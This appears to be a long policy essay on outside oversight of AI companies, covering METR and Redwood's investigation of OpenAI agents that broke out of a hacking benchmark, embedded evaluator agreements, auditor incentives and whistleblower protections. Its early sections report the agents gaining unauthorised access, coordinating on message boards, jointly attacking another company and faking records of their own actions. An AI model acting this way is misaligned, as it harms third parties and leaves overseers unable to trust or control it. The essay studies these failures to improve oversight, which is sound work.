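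Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work on site with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days on its premises. OpenAI invited them back twice, in early and mid-August, for a total of six days. They took no payment but used free API credits that they valued at roughly $400,000. They published on 26 August.

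The agreement covered seven questions. The investigators would establish which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether they collaborated. At OpenAI's request, they would also examine whether ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark the agents were attempting, had contributed to their behaviour. That last question was sensible, even though it could have served to shift blame onto the benchmark. The benchmark's developers estimated that some 30–40% of its targets were impossible to break into in the intended way, and the investigators concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

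The first six questions resembled ones that METR had proposed the day before the agreement, in a post on how outsiders should investigate such incidents. Three other topics from that post did not make it into the agreement:

- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training and how OpenAI could address it

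The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI had disclosed that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May, and that they continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July, but the investigators could examine neither. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because that was when a model first gained administrator access to an internal system, but checking whether this was the first time was also out of scope.

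These limits probably shaped the report more than any later editing did. It describes in great detail what the agents did during one week in July, but readers cannot learn from it whether OpenAI should have foreseen this or whether the company's repairs will work. Those questions matter most for correction.

For the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way will contain many attackers, so it is a poor guide to how many agents refrained from attacking. The investigators pointed out the gaps in their private drafts. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had accessed the main message board. To check whether this set was complete, the team tried to trace 100 random messages from the board to agents in the set. They concluded that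 those agents were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

The team also corrected a mistake on the extra third visit, when it learned that "PHASEONE" on the message board was the name of an agent, one of the main organisers. The team had thought the word referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the fuller data, but the original plan was for two days, and the second and third visits depended on OpenAI's invitation. If OpenAI had not invited the team back, the public report would have been based on the selected transcripts.

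Other limits depended less on OpenAI's choices. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the analysis. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The other roughly 95% were copies of an internal research model. OpenAI had deactivated that model and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either.

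OpenAI had agreed at the outset that the team could describe the scope and terms of the work in general, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It used this right to cap verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning at thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version, so the published report paraphrases some of them and marks each paraphrase. OpenAI also removed some context about how the internal model was trained and used. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where marked.

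The company's comments went beyond confidentiality. METR and Redwood disclosed that they had made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's feedback. Some of these changes may have made the report more accurate, but outsiders can't tell which without the earlier draft.

In a footnote, the investigators write that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that they were "consciously aware" their work might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents. They say these considerations affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their claims and conclusions. This is the access dependence described in the model, though much of it is unselfish, because the investigators were concerned about access for all outside investigators, not only METR.

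They also described OpenAI as very forthcoming and called the exercise an excellent precedent for independent investigations. They spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers. Over the three visits, OpenAI raised the speed at which they could run their analysis from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, at the investigators' request.

Critics who discussed the report online disagreed about the precedent it set, though several praised the investigators. Some thought the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. Others objected to using a model from the incident to analyse it. The harshest objection was that the report should not be called independent, because the company could redact it and the investigators needed the company's goodwill to return. One critic wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US transport safety board has after a plane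 crash.

The critics go too far in calling the investigation "not independent at all". The report disclosed that around 700 agents had joined an attack on another company and that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done. A company with complete editorial control would hardly have chosen to publish that. But the critics are right about the precedent, because every favourable feature of the investigation depended on OpenAI's consent, and the next developer may be less willing.

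### The dispute over embedded evaluators

Evaluators tried that autumn to get better terms in writing. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators in his company and argued that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI promised "editorial independence", alongside Altman's pledge of employee-like access. The White House accord later that month endorsed independent evaluation but did not set the terms.

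Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. According to Tom's Guide, it also argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic seems not to meet that condition. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that people must be able to trust what evaluators report, "so independence and transparency are critical".

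Researchers proposed more detailed designs at the same time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. Apollo also warns that embedding may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

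The contract talks looked different from the pledges. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The two sources described a fear that evaluators would pass secrets to rivals. By 8 October, another source said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

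Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while building a relationship with them. OpenAI replied that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacted confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of the account, at least for new firms.

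On 15 October Anthropic announced terms much closer to what Amodei had promised. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. The highest tier adds employee-like access, which METR received. Six of its staff got company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

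This is better than the summer's terms at OpenAI, but the tiers give evaluators an incentive to please the company. An evaluator in the lowest tier needs the company's approval both to publish its current report and to move up to a tier where it can publish without approval, so the model's V is highest for the evaluators with the least protection. SecureBio is in this position as it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said that it will consider wider access and publication rights afterwards.

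OpenAI made its agreements a month later. In October it had dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom believed they were dismissed because of their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, sets out protocols on scope, employee discussions, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms for each of the four organisations in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* confirms the length and subject of Transluce's assessment. The following arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic were in place by December 2026.

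| Evaluator and company | Task | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices; six staff | No company veto; narrow redactions, open to public challenge |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Company approval needed |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Still under discussion in October |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer; six staff for four months | Two reports; redactions for confidentiality, not because a finding is unfavourable |
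| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | No public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

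Under an unusual rule in its terms, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that someone had switched off a monitor for a week, for example, Apollo could look for the logs. If it found none and OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also turns much of what staff know into leads that only OpenAI can confirm.

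OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment. The first phase of METR's assessment instead covers a single run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, though METR chooses its priorities within that run. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring still depended on agreement about its scope.

Goodfire is harder to classify as an auditor. ITPro had already noted that OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its work, and thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money suggests some independence, but it is awkward for Goodfire to audit a company that might buy it.

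Thezvi welcomes the agreements as a voluntary step with credible partners, but objects that none of the four provides for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. The three researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, who had been closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation, thought the structure made it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. The researchers have reason to resent OpenAI as well as inside knowledge, but the published terms support the critics' objection about scope.

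METR's experience is some evidence against a high q. It published an unflattering account of OpenAI's agents in August, and by the end of November it had the best access anyone had announced at Anthropic and a new agreement with OpenAI. But both companies were under intense public pressure to let evaluators in, and turning away the best-known evaluator would have looked terrible. The test will be whether an evaluator is dropped for a blunt report once public attention has faded.

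### A field experiment with pollution auditors

The usual remedy for these conflicts is to stop the audited company from choosing and paying its auditor. Economists tested this in a two-year experiment on industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat already required plants with a high potential for pollution to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant picked its auditor and paid the bill. The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants. They randomly put 233 plants under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed several things at once:

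- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how accurate their readings had been.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, while independent measurements put the share at 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Those who worked under both systems also reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than any difference in honesty between individuals.

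Plants in the new system then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Better auditing therefore led to outside correction as well as better paperwork, which most studies of auditing can't show.

Random assignment and a central pool reduce access dependence, pushing q towards zero, because an auditor's next job no longer depends on pleasing the current client. Rechecking instead makes it risky to stay silent. Let c be the chance that a recheck exposes a suppressed finding and P the penalty if it does. The auditor then publishes if R + cP ≥ qV. With the earlier numbers, R = 2, V = 10 and q = 0.3, the auditor withholds the finding without rechecks. Adding a one-in-five chance of exposure and a penalty of 10 raises the left side to 4, against an expected loss of 3, so the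 auditor publishes even though the company still controls access.

The Gujarat experiment tested its reforms as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. AI evaluators have so far adopted at most one of them. METR refuses fees, but its clients still choose their auditor. It would be a mistake to expect the Gujarat results from refusing fees alone.

Several other differences weaken the comparison. The audits in Gujarat were compulsory, and the regulator could punish a plant that broke the limit, whereas an AI developer that dislikes its randomly assigned evaluator can withdraw from a voluntary scheme. AI evaluators are also scarce and specialised. A lottery among the few groups that exist could easily send biology experts to test a model's hacking skills. The draw would therefore have to include only teams with suitable expertise, and for some subjects there may be only one.

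The deeper problem is that a model's willingness to deceive, unlike particulates, has no agreed unit or legal limit. These let a second particulate reading show that the first was wrong, but two honest teams could read the same thousand transcripts and disagree about what the agents intended.

Rechecking should carry over best to narrow, repeatable tests. If one evaluator reports that a model refused 97% of dangerous requests, another team can run the same requests on the same version and check whether the figure holds within the margin of chance. Developers could fund this now through a common pool, with a body outside the companies drawing the names of the second teams. Developers would need to give those teams the same access as the first. For an investigation like the one at OpenAI, a second team would also need the transcripts and earlier drafts, which OpenAI could refuse to share.

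## What it costs employees to leave or to speak

Auditors often depend on employees to tell them where to look. An engineer may know which internal model misbehaves, which logs recorded it and which manager decided to carry on. Employees may also notice a problem long before any auditor arrives. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter to OpenAI by twenty House Democrats, who cited The New York Times.

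If the account is accurate, someone saw the flaw and reported it to people who could have fixed it but chose not to. An employee in that position can take the warning outside the company or resign in protest, but either choice can mean losing a job and a great deal of money.

### Equity, contracts and careers

AI companies pay many researchers partly in equity, meaning shares or similar rights to part of the company's value. Equity usually vests, or becomes the employee's own, over several years, and employees who leave forfeit the unvested part. Suppose a researcher receives equity worth $2 million that vests evenly over four years. If she leaves after 18 months, she keeps $750,000 and forfeits $1.25 million. If the company's value has tripled by then, the equity she forfeits is worth $3.75 million. This arrangement is lawful and common, but it makes resigning over a safety concern most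 expensive at the fastest-growing companies.

Vested equity can also tie people to a private company, because they cannot sell it on a stock exchange and usually have to wait for a sale that the company organises under its own rules. A former employee who criticises the company may fear that it will exclude her from the next sale, even though she owns her shares.

Contracts restrict speech more directly. A confidentiality agreement forbids staff to disclose non-public information, such as the design of an unreleased model. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is true and rests entirely on public documents. Both are generally lawful in the United States, with some exceptions:

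- Under a federal law of 2016, people may confidentially give a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer if their only purpose is to report a suspected violation of law.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, bars companies from using agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations to it.
- California voids terms in exit agreements that would stop people from describing unlawful conduct at work.

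All three exceptions depend on a suspected breach of the law, so they do little for an engineer who thinks a lawful product is dangerous.

Non-compete terms bar former staff from working for a rival for a set time. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, treats almost all of them as void. Many other places, including Britain, enforce them if they are reasonable. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some British staff to terms of up to a year, in some cases on full pay. A long notice period has a similar effect, since the employee is still bound by the job's duties while her knowledge goes out of date. Such terms mainly restrict leaving, but they can also discourage employees from speaking up, because someone who expects to lose her job for it will want another employer to go to.

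Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. Some statutes forbid particular reasons, such as punishing a worker for reporting a crime, but a dispute then depends on the employer's motive, which is hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites the case of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the firing had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Her colleagues could not tell which account was right, and those who suspected retaliation had a reason to keep quiet.

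Dismissed employees can lose more than their salary. A foreign employee on an H-1B work visa generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. There are also few leading AI companies, and their managers know one another. Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its Ethical AI team, after she protested a colleague's dismissal. She later said she had been terrified of never getting another job in technology, San Francisco Public Press reported. It also reported that the AI employees who signed a well-known open letter in 2024 continued their careers, whereas some people who exposed wrongdoing at Meta spent years out of work. The risk to a career therefore varies, and employees have to judge it in advance.

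Someone who resigns also loses colleagues, influence over the next decision and access to the systems that worried her. These losses can be a good reason for a conscientious person to stay and argue. Because former employees no longer have inside access, their evidence becomes less useful with each new model.

### The 2024 exit agreements and "A Right to Warn"

In May 2024 Vox published details of the agreements that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. These included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and a ban on revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity. San Francisco Public Press reports that William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, described the same terms to a Senate hearing that September.

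Companies often offer departing staff extra money in return for silence. OpenAI's terms were harsher because they threatened pay that people had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake, according to Sayidali and colleagues. He refused to sign because he wanted to be free to warn the public.

Within days of the report, Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company told former staff that it would not do so in future. It also released them from their promises not to criticise it, except where the promises were mutual. They still had a duty to protect trade secrets.

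The threat could have silenced people even though OpenAI never carried it out. Signers could not mention the agreement, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was content or bound by contract to stay silent. The company changed its terms under pressure from the press, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

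1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and would not punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support a culture of open criticism, in which current and former staff could raise concerns with the public as well as those bodies, provided they protected trade secrets.
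4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept because it asks an employer to tolerate a leak. The letter limits the request by saying that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. But the employee and the company are likely to disagree about whether that process has failed.

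### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three had openly criticized the pace or direction of AI development. According to thezvi, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so.

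A Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of what led to the dismissals. Over the summer, the three raised concerns inside OpenAI about new model designs that could make AI more capable but harder to understand. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs in which models write down less of their reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal Slack channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

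Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He communicated with Greenblatt, who was working on it, through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into a suspected leak, and its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, Balesni says, and found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

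**The researchers' account.** Each describes a different explanation from the company.

Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Korbak says the company gave him one reason for firing him, the way he had communicated with METR, but didn't tell him what he had said wrong or when. In a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces, he says "talking to METR was my job" and that he believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking.

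Wang says that OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she says the IT department did not act when she asked it to remove access she no longer needed. The inbox was merged with her own in her phone's mail app, she wrote in a post quoted by Financial Express. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and immediately told the executive.

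All three say they never shared confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They and Greenblatt deny being The Information's source. In an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three wrote that Korbak had believed he was acting within company policy, at a time when staff were still working out the rules for an unprecedented investigation. They also wrote that Balesni had kept his managers informed.

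OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its public statement, which The Indian Express prints in full, describes a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers' letter had covered. The company denies that it has ever fired anyone, including the three, for raising concerns, and says it is extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes.

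OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, KJZZ reports. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox, which leaves open whether it objected to how Wang used that access. OpenAI later used the phrase "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

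By late October OpenAI had not published what information it believed the researchers had mishandled, who had received it or which rules they had broken. The company says it generally keeps employment matters private. That policy is normal and can protect the people dismissed, but these researchers had asked the company to put its concerns to them in writing. The disappearing messages don't settle the matter either, because once deleted they could neither prove a leak nor clear the researchers. Korbak calls such messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, though an investigator looking for a leak could reasonably find them suspicious.

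The public evidence on motive is also mixed. OpenAI had tolerated sharp public criticism from these researchers, which fits its claim that it did not punish them for speaking out. But Balesni and Korbak both say the company cited their contact with outside safety groups, and such contact was part of Korbak's job. The Hans India quotes Balesni as saying that part of him hopes for an innocent explanation, a "badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

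The three say former colleagues have told them they are now afraid to speak to third parties or to raise concerns. This is second-hand testimony from people in a dispute with the company, but the fear would make sense even if OpenAI had good grounds, because its staff can't see what those grounds were. Employees who don't know exactly what is forbidden will probably avoid some things that are allowed. In their letter, the researchers therefore asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also urged the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators and to preserve the ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations.

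Representative Greg Casar of Texas led the House Democrats' letter of 29 October, which asked for answers by 13 November. Constantin reports that the lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups and oversight bodies, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. OpenAI's November list of employees who may talk freely to its embedded assessors gives those on it some of the clarity the researchers had asked for, but may make everyone else more cautious.

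### The employers' case for confidentiality

A few sentences about how a company trains or designs its best model could save a rival months of work, and a leaked idea can't be recovered. Anthropic withholds model architectures even from METR's embedded staff because it considers the risk of a leak too high. Spying is also a plausible worry. The Free Press Journal reports that, weeks before the researchers' story broke, authorities arrested a Saudi national for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI.

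Employers also argue that broad legal protection for whistleblowers invites abuse. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored California's AI safety law, told San Francisco Public Press that if too many people qualified for the protections, many more might use them unfairly. He said the leading companies wanted to protect their trade secrets and avoid public disputes with whistleblowers. These concerns have some merit. A worker can be sincere but mistaken about a model's dangers, and staff may stop writing down their disagreements if the company discloses all of them.

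These arguments support limiting who receives a report more than they support preventing one. A regulator can keep a trade secret confidential, and California exempts reports that whistleblowers make under its AI law from public-records requests. The arguments are strongest against public disclosure of technical details and much weaker as a defence of non-disparagement agreements, since an employee can criticise a company's priorities without revealing how its models work.

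### What the law protects

Most American whistleblower laws for private companies protect reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing. These laws work reasonably well for fraud, where the employee can point to a rule that someone broke, but badly for new technology, because a model may be able to cause serious harm before any legislature has considered the risk. "A Right to Warn" made this point in 2024.

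Some laws instead protect reports of danger, whether or not the danger involves a violation. The laws and the pending federal bill differ mainly as follows.

| Law or bill | Whom it covers | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Suspected violations of law, including of SB 53 |
| California's SB 53 | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Violations of its AI rules and dangers from "catastrophic risk", even if lawful |
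| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees and contractors | Suspected violations and substantial, specific dangers to public health or safety |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law and failures to respond to specific dangers |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors and job applicants; also relatives who might face retaliation | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act |

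The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for reporting a danger or violation to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. It also may not use a contract to prevent such a report. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the report is true.

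Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and responses with directors and officers at least once a quarter. If a report accuses a director or officer, the company does not have to share it with that person. These rules make it harder for a middle manager to suppress a complaint, though the board can still do nothing about it.

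If a case reaches court, the employee must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. Suppose a company fires an engineer for misusing a database a week after she reports a danger to the Attorney General. If she can show that the report played a part, the company must show convincingly that it would have fired her for the misuse alone, not just that the misuse happened. This rule makes proving motive less difficult, though some difficulty remains.

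*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, identifies several gaps that make the law's scope narrow. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. A danger to 49 people does not qualify, and neither does a huge cyberattack that a person directs. An engineer may have no way to estimate whether a fault could hurt 40 people or 60.

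It is also unclear who counts as "covered". LawAI thinks the wording probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but a court may have to decide. SB 53 does not protect contractors and outside evaluators, even though companies hire them for work such as adversarial testing. Coverage can also depend on information that companies keep private. The threshold for being a frontier developer depends on how much computing power a developer has used, so in January 2026 LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers.

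Earlier drafts of SB 53 covered contractors and board members, but amendments in the first week of September 2025 removed them, according to San Francisco Public Press. The outlet's comparison table overstates the law's limits by suggesting that it never protects a warning before harm occurs, since it covers foreseeable catastrophic risks. But the outlet is right that SB 53 is narrower than federal laws for aviation, railways and motor vehicles, which protect both employees and contractors who report safety hazards, whether or not those hazards could cause a catastrophe.

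SB 53's most useful protection may be indirect. A large developer must follow its own published safety framework and must not make materially misleading statements about it. LawAI explains that breaking either rule violates state law, so any employee can report it under California's general whistleblower law. An engineer who sees a manager skip a promised test can therefore report it without having to predict how many people might die.

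An employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face breach, in which agents escaped a test and attacked another company, could probably not have shown a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But if OpenAI's framework had promised a safeguard that the test lacked, the employee could have reported the missing safeguard.

Neither California law lists independent evaluators or journalists among the people to whom employees can safely report, so telling METR about a danger doesn't carry the same legal protection as telling the Attorney General. Any claim by Balesni, Korbak or Wang under these laws would probably have to be based on anything they had told managers or public authorities, not on their contact with outside researchers.

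Penalties are another weakness. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. An employee who saw a one-in-ten chance of losing $2 million in equity would face an expected loss of $200,000, twenty times the maximum fine. A successful lawsuit can cost the company more, and SB 53 lets courts award legal fees and issue orders to stop retaliation while a case continues, but the employee still has to endure the case. It is also unclear what the Attorney General could do about a danger that breaks no law.

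New York's general law already protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and the state will rely on it for AI employees. LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can qualify. This test is far more practical than California's threshold of 50 people.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. Its main advantage is its standard of a "substantial and specific" danger, which has protected federal employees for decades. It would also stop companies from requiring private arbitration of whistleblower disputes, Sayidali and colleagues explain. People would have six years to file a claim, but the bill offers no reward for reporting, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

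In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to speed up the original bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one, when Democrats will control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes many Democrats as eager to investigate technology companies. That improves the prospects for some kind of AI law, but this bill may still not get a vote.

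The European Union's Whistleblower Directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to run an internal reporting channel. Workers can also go directly to a public authority. The directive protects disclosure to the public only in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. The European AI Office, which supervises the most powerful models, opened an anonymous online channel in November 2025. The directive's protections have covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026.

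European protection also depends on a breach of law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee can report a failure to do so even if the risk itself is not illegal. The main limit is geographical. A researcher in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report, but she may not be able to rely on European employment protections if her American employer fires her.

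### Company policies

A company can promise more than the law requires. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage staff from publicly raising safety concerns, and to let former employees reveal the existence of any non-disparagement clause in their exit agreements. OpenAI's agreements had been so effective because they banned criticism and kept the ban secret, and Anthropic's promise addressed both.

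In 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven leading AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. The EU's Code of Practice, which came out the same month, lists publishing such a policy as one way for a developer to show a healthy attitude to risk. SB 53 requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights, but its whistleblower chapter does not require companies to publish their internal procedures.

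If a company publishes its policy on raising concerns, job applicants can read the rules before they accept equity that will make leaving expensive, and outsiders can check whether the company follows its own procedure after a complaint. OpenAI published a policy, but a dispute still arose two years later over whether its researchers had used an approved channel to talk to an evaluator. A policy would be more useful if it named the outside bodies that staff may contact, the information they may share and the apps they may use. It could also require a written reason for any dismissal that follows such contact. An independent person could review that reason without making trade secrets public.

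## How developer communities filter outside criticism

Someone who raises a warning despite their contract and the fear of dismissal still has to convince somebody who can act on it. The people who judge the warning at an AI company mostly talk to others in their own field: colleagues, researchers at nonprofits and rival companies, funders, and the regulars on a few online forums. A community like this can filter out criticism even without a rule against it.

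### Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of closed group that people often confuse. Members of an epistemic bubble don't hear relevant outside voices, while members of an echo chamber hear them but have learned to distrust them.

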